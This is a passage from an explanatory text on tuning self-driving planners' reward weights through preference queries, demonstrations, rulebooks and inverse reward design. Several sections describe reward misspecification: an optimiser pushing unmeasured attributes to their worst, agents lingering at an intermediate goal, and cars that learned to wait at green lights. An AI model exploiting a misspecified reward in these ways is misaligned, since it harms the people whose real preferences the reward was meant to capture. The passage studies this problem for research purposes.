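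| Weights | Start | Chance of "B over C" | After first answer | Chance of "B over A" | After both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Balanced | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.88 | **0.61** |
| Cautious | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

For the brisk weights, the first update gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.98 + 1.00) = 0.19. The first answer hardly separates balanced from cautious passengers, since both dislike the brisk overtake. The second answer makes the cautious weights unlikely. The brisk weights remain fairly probable because B and C have almost the same cost under them (4.5 and 4.3), so a brisk passenger would pick B nearly half the time.

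As in maximum-entropy IRL, the overall size of the weights affects the probabilities. Writing the cautious weights as (1, 3, 3) instead of (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) would lower their final probability from 0.08 to 0.01. To keep weights comparable, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, limit the overall size of each set. Real weights can also take any value, so their program uses a random sample of 1,000 sets instead of a list of three.

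### Choosing the next question

A comparison between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information. If seven weights could each take one of four values, there would be 4⁷ = 2¹⁴ combinations, and finding the right one would take at least 14 comparisons, even with the best possible questions and error-free answers. Programs therefore select questions that are likely to be informative, an approach called active learning.

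Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by volume removal. Multiplying the probabilities by the likelihood of an answer brings their total below 1, and the volume removed is the amount lost before rescaling. In the example, "B over C" removes 0.19 and "C over B" would remove 0.81. Before the answer is known, the program weights each amount by the probability of that answer, so the expected removal is 0.81 × 0.19 + 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 0.31. In a driving simulator, they found that their method learned the weights faster than methods that did not choose questions actively.

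*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a question that shows the same trajectory twice. The program assigns equal probability to both answers, so it calculates that either will remove half the volume, but the answer provides no information. The method had worked in practice because the highest-scoring question is hard to find, and the search usually settles on a different one. Even then, it can produce questions that people struggle to answer, such as whether a robot should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

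Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

The first term is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second is high when even a passenger with known weights would be unsure, so subtracting it favours questions that passengers can answer confidently. This table compares the two methods for the first question in the overtaking example.

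| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| B or C | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| A or B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| A or C | 0.47 | **0.74** |
| The same trajectory twice | **0.50** | 0 |

The best question to ask first would have been whether the passenger prefers to stay behind or overtake briskly, and it is still the best one to ask after the two answers above. A passenger with balanced weights would probably choose to stay behind, which has a cost of 10 compared with 12 for overtaking briskly. That answer would raise the probability of balanced weights from 0.61 to 0.86.

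Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods by asking 15 participants 30 questions each in a driving simulator. Half the questions came from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier and said less often that they could not tell the options apart. They also preferred a trajectory based on the weights learned from those questions. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features by importance, so a passenger who has never thought about the features might answer less consistently.

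A program can also learn from the answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this answer by assuming a minimum difference that people can notice. If that minimum is 1 in the overtaking example, a brisk passenger would call B and C about equal 46 per cent of the time, and a balanced passenger only 4 per cent. In simulations, allowing this answer led to fewer wrong answers.

The same paper has the program stop asking questions when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of a passenger's time each bit of information is worth.

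*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) argues that a learned reward should be judged by the behaviour it leads to, not by how exact its weights are. For example, the planner overtakes this truck gently both for a passenger who gives discomfort and closeness a weight of 0.5 each and for one who gives them 1.5 each. A question that tells these two passengers apart is useful only if the car may also meet the faster truck, where their choices differ.

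### Asking for the reason

A passenger who picks a trajectory usually has some idea why. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) therefore also asked people, after each comparison, which feature was most responsible for their choice.

Their model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward between the two trajectories. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference in its value between the trajectories, and the chance of naming the feature rises exponentially with that contribution.

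Knowing which feature mattered most to a passenger can distinguish passengers whom comparisons alone cannot. For example, one passenger may have weights of (1, 0.6, 0) and ignore closeness, while another has weights of (1, 0, 0.6) and ignores discomfort. Both rate C better than B by exactly 0.2, so asking them to choose between B and C can't show which of them is in the car. If the passenger adds that discomfort mattered most, the first set of weights becomes about six times as likely as the second (with β = 1, the ratio is exp(0.6 × 3) ≈ 6).

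Basu and colleagues tested the idea with ten students who had each driven for at least a year. The reward had seven features: distance to the lane centre, distance to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane and not reversing. The questions came from a pool of 7,000, built from 40 traffic scenes and the 19 plausible reward functions left after the researchers removed those that, for example, encouraged the car to crash.

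Each student answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it, and the program learned a separate set of weights from each set of answers. The students then compared the resulting trajectories in ten new scenes. They chose the trajectory based on the feature questions 74 per cent of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on whether it matched what they wanted, whether it balanced safety and efficiency, and whether they would like to ride in a car that drove that way.

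The feature questions may also have made people's comparisons more reliable. In a pilot, the researchers estimated β at 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. If two trajectories differ in reward by 0.5, a person with a β of 1.6 picks the better one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for a β of 5.65. One possible reason is that the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

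The 74 per cent figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Twenty queries with a feature question can give the program 40 answers, so a fairer test would have matched the two methods on time or number of answers. Both methods also used volume removal, which may have made some of the comparison-only questions needlessly hard. Neither method was tested against a well-tuned default planner, so we do not know whether the students would have preferred their personalised car to an ordinary one.

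Students could skip the feature question if they were unsure. In simulations, skipping improved learning, but performance fell when the program chose its questions based on predicted skips. Basu and colleagues had expected the opposite and suggest that volume removal works badly with this more detailed model of the user.

### Saving time with batches and demonstrations

A program can take longer to choose a good question than a person takes to answer it. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulator, the program took an average of 79.2 seconds per question when it chose them one at a time. Choosing ten at once reduced this to about 5.5 seconds per question.

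Ten questions chosen together can easily be near copies of each other. The best method tested starts with the 200 most informative candidates, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and discards the less informative one until ten remain. The program cannot use the answer to one question when choosing the next in the same batch, so batches generally need more questions in total. Part of the speed-up came from drawing the candidate trajectories in advance, which the one-at-a-time method did not do.

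Ten people then answered 150 questions about driving. About 70 were enough for the learned weights to produce safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. At the original pace, a person would have waited 92 minutes for those 70 questions, compared with about six and a half minutes when they were generated in batches.

The reward had four features: staying in the lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions. Most people's weights were very similar, probably because the questions were mainly about driving normally. But one person preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another thought some collisions were only near misses, and acceptable for the sake of speed. A planner that learns from passengers' choices therefore needs hard constraints that those choices cannot change.

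Starting with a demonstration can reduce the number of questions needed. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a simulated car learned as much about a simulated user's weights from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 30 questions alone. But the researchers generated that demonstration from the user's true weights, whereas a real passenger may drive more briskly than they want to be driven.

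The risk depends on how reliable the program assumes the demonstration is. Suppose the passenger with balanced weights overtakes briskly when driving, and then gives the same two answers as before. If the program treats the demonstration as just as reliable as the answers (β = 1), it still puts the probability of brisk weights at 95 per cent. With a β of 0.02 for the demonstration, it puts the probability of balanced weights at 60 per cent and of brisk weights at 33 per cent. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 for demonstrations in their experiments, although their features have different units.

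Another experiment used a robot arm and 15 participants to compare learning from five demonstrations with learning from one demonstration and 15 questions. People thought the robot did the task better when it learned with questions, and they preferred training it that way. They did not find it easier, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

### Comparing whole rides

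The methods described so far assume that the passenger's preferences are themselves a weighted sum of the features. Theiner and colleagues avoid this assumption by treating the planner's weights as settings to adjust. They use preferential Bayesian optimisation, which finds good settings when each trial is demanding to run and the only feedback is which of two trials was better.

The planner minimises travel time plus the weighted squares of five features, which are acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, lengthwise jerk and sideways jerk. In each round, the car drives the same route twice with different weights, and the passenger says which ride was better. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates how much the passenger would like untried weights, based on how similar they are to weights already tried. The program uses these estimates to choose a next pair in which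 the better ride is likely to be very good. Constraints on grip and road boundaries apply throughout.

In their scenario, the standard method needed an impractical number of rides to tune more than three weights. Early rides could also be very uncomfortable, because the program had to try extreme settings to learn that passengers dislike them.

Theiner and colleagues addressed both problems by starting the program with comparisons based on human driving. They recorded 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre test track, driven in five styles by experienced drivers who were told to drive either comfortably or quickly. They built a model of human driving from four of the styles and used it as a virtual passenger. They then tried five values of each weight, or 3,125 combinations, and scored each combination by how well the resulting drive matched the model. They used the 243 pairs with the largest differences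 in score as the program's first comparisons. The program treats these as less reliable than the real passenger's answers, so the passenger can overrule them.

The fifth style stood in for the real passenger. In one run, the standard method took about 60 rounds, or 288 kilometres of driving at two laps per round, to reach the level of regret that the new method reached in its first round. The new method did consistently better over five runs of each, and mostly avoided extreme speeds and harsh combinations of braking and cornering.

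The experiment used no human passengers. A simulated passenger chose whichever lap was more like a recorded human drive, so the experiment tested how quickly the program could learn to copy a driver. The program's head start came from drivers on the same track, which probably made it more useful than it would be for a passenger who wants a gentler ride than any of those drivers gave. The method might still work for such a passenger, but it could need many more rides.

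### Corrections and takeovers

The program can also learn from a passenger's corrections. If the car begins a brisk overtake and the passenger asks for a gentler one, the program can treat the request as a choice of B over C and update the weights as before, without a separate session of questions.

A takeover shows only that the person rejected what the car was doing. In the overtaking example, this is almost as informative, because learning that the passenger would choose something other than C also gives probabilities of 0.19, 0.40 and 0.41. In other scenes, the alternatives to the rejected trajectory may differ widely from each other, and the program would learn less. People also take over because they fear a collision, and those takeovers may reveal a fault in the forecasts rather than anything about the person's weights.

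Schwager and colleagues' system at Porsche learned from pedal corrections without inferring any weights. It could therefore improve the driving only on familiar routes, whereas learned weights could also apply to new ones.

A car can also ask for guidance during the drive. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) tested this on a simulated crowded highway, where the car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The method has an adjustable threshold for asking, so a designer can accept worse driving in exchange for fewer questions. It outperformed the alternatives when they asked a similar number of questions. A program with the correct preferences built in answered the questions. A real passenger might be asleep, or might not have time to answer before the car has to act.

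### Limits of asking

In the driving studies with real people, participants judged clips of simulated trajectories instead of riding in a car. A clip can show how close the car comes to a truck, but the viewer does not feel the jerk. Viewers also aren't delayed themselves when the car sits behind a truck for a minute, so they may underestimate how much they would mind the wait. Weights learned from clips could therefore be wrong for both comfort and time. Having passengers ride through both options would fix this, but it takes longer, the traffic will be different the second time, and the passenger has to remember the first ride.

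A single mistaken answer can badly distort the program's estimate of a passenger's weights if β is too high. When β is 1, a passenger with balanced weights should pick B over C 98 per cent of the time. If they tap C by mistake on the first question, the probability of brisk weights rises from 0.33 to 0.97. They would have to answer the same question correctly five more times before balanced weights became more likely than brisk ones. Asking them to choose between A and C instead would correct the error faster, because one choice of A would lower the probability of brisk weights to 0.31. A lower β reduces the effect of a mistaken answer, but the program then needs more answers overall.

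Another obstacle is the effort of answering questions. Someone setting up their own car might answer 20, but a robotaxi passenger on a ten-minute trip is unlikely to. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes ways to get more information from each question, including asking people to rank several trajectories or to indicate on a scale how much they prefer one, but these questions take more thought to answer. A company could also start each new passenger with the weights that earlier passengers preferred and use a few questions to adjust them.

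The program can only learn weights for the features it has, however many questions people answer. The seven features in Basu and colleagues' study include closeness to other cars but not acceleration or jerk, while Theiner and colleagues' five include acceleration and jerk but not closeness. Neither set could fully describe what the passenger in the overtaking example cares about, which is time, discomfort and closeness.

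As with demonstrations, a missing feature can distort the other weights. If a planner has no feature for discomfort and a passenger picks B over C because C is too jerky, the program will put a higher weight on closeness instead. The car will then leave wider gaps and may still swing out sharply. The passenger could keep correcting it without solving the problem, unless an engineer adds the missing feature or the program can learn new ones.

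## When no fixed set of weights fits

Tuning, demonstrations and preference queries are all ways of finding weights for a given list of features, but sometimes no fixed set of weights matches what the passenger wants. The list may leave out something the passenger cares about, or the passenger may want different trade-offs in different scenes. Some compromises between features never have the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weights are. A weighted sum also treats every outcome as tradable, including outcomes that people may not want a car to trade at all.

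### A feature the planner lacks

A planner with no feature for closeness gives a wide gap and a narrow one the same score. Such omissions are common. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten reward functions they studied in detail left out something important.

A missing feature can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the passenger behind the slow truck has balanced weights, and the planner weights time and discomfort correctly but doesn't measure closeness. It calculates costs of 9, 6 and 7 for A, B and C, so it still overtakes gently (B), as the passenger wants. Now suppose it searches more thoroughly and finds a version of B that saves 0.1 units of time by passing much closer to the truck, with features (2.9, 3, 6). The planner calculates a cost of 5.9 for this version and chooses it. The more thorough search has made the ride worse, because under the passenger's weights the new version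 has a cost of 11.9, compared with 8 for B, a regret of 3.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources make some combinations impossible. A machine receives an objective that depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L, and keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

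If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score higher. In the same way, the planner can give up spare room beside the truck to save time.

Reaching a minimum need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when it is one. Let U(s) be the person's utility in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is possible. They assume that for every utility level u, the set of states with

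C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any u, however low, the machine eventually pushes the person's utility down to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Among the states that the person would still accept, those with utility of at least u, one has the highest score on the machine's objective. From that state, the machine can lower an omitted attribute and raise a measured one, which gives a higher score than any acceptable state has. A machine that keeps improving its score must therefore reach a state that the person would not accept.

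In the paper's example, a system recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but the system optimises only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the system optimises.

A car's planner doesn't fully fit the model. Hard constraints keep the car outside a safety margin, and no trip lasts forever, so closeness cannot get worse without limit. The theorem doesn't predict unlimited harm to passengers, but it does give a reason to expect that a planner will let anything it doesn't measure get as bad as the constraints allow.

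One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in an objective that values the measured attributes correctly would then be a real gain. But a car cannot overtake a truck without changing its distance from it, and engineers cannot hold constant something they haven't thought of.

The other remedy is to revise the objective as the machine works. With no assumptions about how the machine behaves, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. A better guarantee is possible if the machine is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only when this helps the measured ones. The person can then choose the J attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource, let the machine improve those, and choose again. This guarantees an improvement as long as the machine changes the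 world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. An engineer who revises a planner between software releases does something similar, but the car makes many decisions between releases.

### Learning the feature from comparisons

If engineers don't know which feature is missing, a program can try to learn it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-written features for a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, which a small neural network computed from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car.

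Each of 15 licensed drivers answered 100 preference queries. The program learned weights for the hand-written features as the answers came in. It then trained the network on the first 70 answers so that the weighted sum, including the new feature, would predict the driver's choices. It used the other 30 to select the best of 40 training runs. The drivers also answered 75 separate queries for testing.

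The learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. The best trajectories for almost all the drivers were nearly identical with the hand-written features alone, but differed visibly from driver to driver once the learned feature was added.

Some of the learned preferences have a plausible meaning. One driver's feature was highest when the car was just to the left of the other vehicle, which Katz and colleagues interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. The network received only the distance to the other vehicle, not whether that vehicle was ahead or behind. When the researchers added that information, they found that the driver preferred to be in front.

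The network used much the same measurements as the hand-written features, so the improvement came mostly from combining them in new ways. For a passenger who minds jerk, someone would still have to add jerk to the network's inputs. The method also needed 100 answers from each person, and the learned feature is harder to inspect than a hand-written one. It did not improve predictions for one driver, and the trajectory produced for that driver was the only one that failed to stay safely on the road and clear of the other car. A learned feature therefore needs the same hard constraints as any other feature.

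Adding features by hand creates a different problem, because a new feature may measure a means to something people want instead of the thing itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple example in which an agent is supposed to reach a final goal but can wait at an intermediate one. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, M, but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the reward function also adds a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent can average M/20 by staying there, which is more than it would average by going on, so it never reaches the final goal. The example is artificial, but the cars that learned to wait at green lights under Roach's reward had a similar incentive to stay where they were.

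### Weights that change with the scene

Even with all the right features, a single set of weights may not describe what one person wants. Preferences in the experiment by Basu and colleagues varied from task to task, and Knox and colleagues expect the right reward to depend on the region and its driving culture.

Suppose the passenger behind the truck has weights of (1, 1, 1) on a dry road and (1, 2, 2) in the rain, and the options have the same features in both. On the dry road, they want to overtake gently (B). In the rain, staying behind (A) has a total penalty of 12 and B has 13, so they want to stay behind. A planner with fixed weights makes the same choice both times. If it always picks B, the passenger's regret is 1 in the rain, and if it always picks A, their regret is 2 on the dry road.

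An engineer could treat "discomfort in the rain" as a separate feature with its own weight. This works for one or two conditions but soon becomes unmanageable. Three features need 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 weights to distinguish wet from dry, town from motorway, and hurried from unhurried passengers.

*Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a neural network to predict the reward weights. In each planning cycle, the network receives 15 feature values for every candidate trajectory, along with the steering and acceleration the trajectory would require, and predicts 15 weights for the next cycle. The planner averages the most recent predictions so the weights don't change abruptly. Training uses the same difference between expected and demonstrated features as maximum-entropy IRL, but it adjusts the network instead of adjusting the reward weights directly.

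The researchers recorded three human drives through central Hamburg and divided the route into four kinds of situation. They compared the network with two simpler methods. One grouped the demonstrations into clusters, learned weights for each cluster and mixed them during driving. The other used separate weights for each kind of situation and was given the current situation as an input. The table shows how close the network's chosen trajectories came to the human drive, relative to those of each simpler method.

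| Situation | Compared with clusters | Compared with weights for that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp curves | 21% closer | Similar |
| Stops, starts and turns at traffic lights | 21% closer | Similar |
| Stops and starts at traffic lights | Similar | 13% closer |
| Lane following | Further away | Further away |

The network did about as well as weights tailored to a known situation, and nobody had to label the situation. It did worse on plain lane following, where its weights varied a lot even though the task hardly changed. An engineer can still read the weights, but has to explain a new set in every planning cycle, and a complaint about one moment of a ride may be hard to trace.

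Rosbach and colleagues again switched off predictions of other road users' movements and measured success by similarity to a human driver. The network therefore learned how drivers change their priorities between a curve and a traffic light. Passengers may want the car to change them differently, and learning their preferences would require their judgements in every kind of scene.

### A compromise that no weights select

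Suppose the truck example has a fourth option, D, in which the car waits behind the truck and overtakes once there is plenty of room. Its features are (5.8, 2.2, 1.6).

D is a reasonable choice because no other option beats it on every feature. It loses less time than staying behind, and it is more comfortable and leaves more room than either way of overtaking immediately. But a planner that minimises a weighted sum never chooses D unless some of the weights are negative.

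To see why, take the midpoint between A and B:

((8 + 3)/2, (1 + 3)/2, (1 + 2)/2) = (5.5, 2, 1.5)

The midpoint of A and B is lower than D on all three features, so it has a lower cost than D under any non-negative weights that aren't all zero. Its cost is the average of the costs of A and B, and the lower of those two costs can't exceed their average. So for any such weights, at least one of A and B has a lower cost than D.

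The same result can be seen on a graph with time lost on the horizontal axis and discomfort on the vertical axis, leaving out closeness for now. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The option with the lowest weighted sum is the first one this line touches as it slides outwards from the origin, keeping its slope. D lies slightly beyond the line that joins A and B, so the sliding line always touches A or B before D. With three features, the lines become planes, but the result is the same.

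The midpoint is no use to the passenger, because the car cannot partly overtake a truck. Such gaps arise in driving because staying behind and overtaking are different manoeuvres, and there may be no good option between them. Small changes to a single manoeuvre, by contrast, usually produce a smooth range of options.

Preference learning also goes wrong for a passenger who wants D. If discomfort and closeness share a weight w and time has a weight of 1, D scores better than A only when w is below 1.22, and better than B only when w is above 2.33. If a passenger picks D over both, no value of w fits both choices. A program that assumes a weighted sum will treat at least one of them as a probable mistake, however many times the passenger repeats it.

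### Minimising the largest weighted cost

A different scoring rule can select D. Instead of adding up the weighted features, the planner takes the largest one for each trajectory and chooses the trajectory where this is smallest:

cost = max(w₁f₁, w₂f₂, …, wₙfₙ)

This table compares the two rules.

| Option | Features | Sum, weights (1, 1, 1) | Sum, weights (1, 2.5, 2.5) | Largest cost, weights (1, 2.5, 2.5) |
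|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay behind | (8, 1, 1) | 10 | **13** | 8 |
| B, overtake gently | (3, 3, 2) | **8** | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| C, overtake briskly | (1, 6, 5) | 12 | 28.5 | 15 |
| D, wait, then overtake | (5.8, 2.2, 1.6) | 9.6 | 15.3 | **5.8** |

In the drawing, points with the same largest cost form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can reach into the dent between A and B. As w rises from zero, the planner chooses C until w reaches 0.5, then B until 1.93, D until 3.64, and A after that, so every option is now available to some passenger.

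The rule ignores everything except the worst weighted feature. With weights of (1, 2.5, 2.5), it would choose a trajectory with features (5.7, 2.2, 2.2) over one with (5.8, 1, 1), more than doubling the comfort and clearance penalties to save a tenth of a unit of time. Adding 5 per cent of the weighted sum to the score corrects this case and still selects D.

The rule's choice also depends on where the count for each feature starts. Suppose the car lost 3 units of time at a red light before it reached the truck, and the planner includes them. A weighted sum rises by the same amount for every option, so the choice stays the same. But under this rule, the largest costs become 11, 7.5, 15 and 8.8, and the planner switches from D to B. Some passengers might agree with the switch, since being late can make people impatient, but a designer should decide deliberately whether to include earlier delays.

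Redesigning the features can also make the planner choose D. If the planner squares each trajectory's total for each feature before adding, weights of (1, 5, 5) give costs of 74, 74, 306 and 70.64, so D has the lowest cost. Squaring penalises extremes more heavily than a plain sum does, but less than a rule based only on the largest cost.

D is worth reaching only for a passenger who dislikes an extreme on any single trip, such as arriving very late. Someone who makes this trip every day could instead have a car that stays behind on half the days and overtakes gently on the others. The features would then average (5.5, 2, 1.5), which is better than D on every feature.

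### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

If a bad outcome has a finite weight, a large enough gain on other features can outweigh it. People may accept such trades between comfort and time, but not, say, driving on the pavement to get past a queue. Hard constraints forbid these trades, but they don't help the planner choose when every available trajectory breaks one.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

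When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves down to the next rule only when they tie. No amount of comfort can make up for a worse result on a higher rule. No trajectory is forbidden outright, so if all of them are bad, the car still picks the least bad. For this reason, Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how badly a trajectory violates a rule. A collision rule, for instance, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash will at least slow down.

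A strict ranking has the opposite fault to a weighted sum, because a tiny improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If closeness ranks first in the truck example, the car stays behind the truck however much time it loses. Thresholds make this less extreme. For example, Censi and colleagues' clearance rule counts only how far the car falls short of a required gap, so any gap at least that wide scores zero.

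Suppose the top rule counts closeness only above 1.8, the next counts discomfort only above 2.5, and the last counts time. B and C violate the top rule. A and D satisfy the first two rules, and D loses less time, so the car chooses D. Ranked rules with thresholds can therefore also reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. But someone has to choose the thresholds, and passengers may disagree about them as much as about weights.

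Rulebooks can still involve weights. A rulebook's order can leave some rules unranked against each other, and developers can combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the planner added a penalty for changing lanes near an intersection to a penalty for turning sharply, and the relative weight of the two penalties determined the car's path.

Another experiment shows how much the order of the rules matters. The researchers made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop and would have hit a vehicle even if both had been standing still. With a single rule for all collisions, the best trajectory was to swerve into the other lane, because the longer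 path allowed more braking before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by another driver, the best trajectory was to stay in lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving the wrong way.

The second ranking allows a faster impact to avoid blame. A manufacturer might want that when a passenger would not, and measuring comfort or speed won't resolve the disagreement. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after public debate. They consider human safety the clear top priority but the order of the other groups open to discussion. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups.

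Ranked rules are also hard to apply under uncertainty, because Censi and colleagues define theirs on complete outcomes and a planner has only forecasts. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision, two trajectories would almost never tie exactly, so the car would choose the safer one, and the lower-ranked rules would hardly ever matter. Designers can treat all risks below some level as equal, but the car then ignores differences between risks below that level, and safety still overrides every other rule when the risk is higher.

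An order of priority can be checked against people's judgements, as Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) did in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They took 92 traffic scenarios, produced several ways of driving through each, and asked annotators which of two they preferred. They then compared a rulebook, written without using the data, with models trained on it, including logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts each choice from a weighted sum, so they could test a ranking and a set of weights against the same human answers. The trained models had an advantage because they learned from the same annotators. The annotators also judged the driving from outside, and an onlooker may care more about a crossed line and less about a delay than someone in the car.

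### Treating the engineer's weights as evidence

Rankings and new features help with problems that an engineer has foreseen. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for scenes that nobody considered. The method treats an engineer's reward function as evidence about what the engineer wants, and interprets it based on the scenes in which the engineer tested it.

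They assume that engineers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in testing:

P(chosen weights | intended weights) ∝ exp(β × expected intended reward in testing)

The expected reward is what the car would earn under the intended weights if it drove the test scenes using the chosen weights. β is higher for a more reliable engineer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the engineer knows the intended reward only implicitly, so the program has to infer it, again with Bayes' rule. A practical approximation is to treat the car's driving in the test scenes under the chosen weights as demonstrations and run IRL on them.

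Suppose an engineer chooses balanced weights after testing them only on the original truck scene, where the car overtakes gently. Weights of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) would have produced the same overtake. If the program treats that overtake as one demonstration, with β at 1 and all three sets equally likely initially, it assigns a probability of 34 per cent to balanced weights, 29 per cent to (1, 2, 0) and 37 per cent to (1, 0, 2). The test therefore provides almost no evidence about how the engineer would trade discomfort against closeness.

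This ambiguity did no harm in testing, but now the car meets an obstacle and can swerve sharply, squeeze through a narrow gap, or slow down and wait. The table gives each option's cost under the three sets of weights.

| Option | Features | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | (3, 6, 1) | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Squeeze through | (3, 1, 5) | **9** | **5** | 13 | 13 |
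| Wait | (7, 2, 1) | 10 | 11 | 9 | **11** |

A planner that takes the engineer's weights literally squeezes through the gap. A planner that minimises the average cost over the three sets does the same, because averaging the costs is the same as using the average weights. To make use of the uncertainty, the planner has to avoid risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the trajectory with the lowest worst-case cost across the three sets, which here means waiting.

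"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world with a simulated designer. The designer's test map contained dirt, grass and a target, but the robot then had to cross maps with 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava when that was the shortest way. With inverse reward design, the robot treated the reward for lava as uncertain, because the test map had contained none, and went around it.

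In another version, two sensors always agreed during testing, but on the new map one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot headed for the target that both sensors identified. The method also helped when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the three familiar types of ground. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference because it learned from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. It had to find weights that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain they were.

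Choosing the best worst case works like minimising the largest weighted cost, but with whole sets of weights in place of single features. It is sensitive to the same arbitrary starting points. Adding 5 units of discomfort to every option in the obstacle scene would not change the differences between the options, but the worst cases would become 25, 15 and 21, and the car would squeeze through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference, such as staying in place or the typical features from testing. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to make the plan cautious.

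The main drawback is excessive caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would go around a pot of gold that the designer had never mentioned. A car that waits whenever a scene is new could annoy riders who already find robotaxis timid, and stopping in a live lane is not always safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, but a car approaching an obstacle has no time for that and would have to ask afterwards. Inferring the weights also requires solving planning problems, which is slow for anything larger than a simple grid.

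Inverse reward design has a more basic limit for passengers, which is that it recovers what the engineer intended. If the engineer wanted a brisk car and the passenger wants a gentle one, the car will still overtake briskly even when the inference is perfect.

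## Adjustable style in neural driving models

An engineer can read and change the weights in a planner that scores trajectories on features. An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor data and outputs a trajectory. It has millions of parameters, but no single one sets how heavily to penalize closeness to other vehicles, so an engineer can't just raise one number when passengers complain that the car passes trucks too closely.

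Developers usually train such networks to imitate recorded drives. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the recordings come from many drivers who behave differently in the same scene, and that the network has no explicit way to tell their styles apart. If some drivers overtook the slow truck gently and others briskly, the network might do either, or something in between, and a passenger could not choose.

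Engineers can still use a weighted reward to train the network, to choose between trajectories it proposes, or as an input that sets how the car drives.

### Training on a weighted reward

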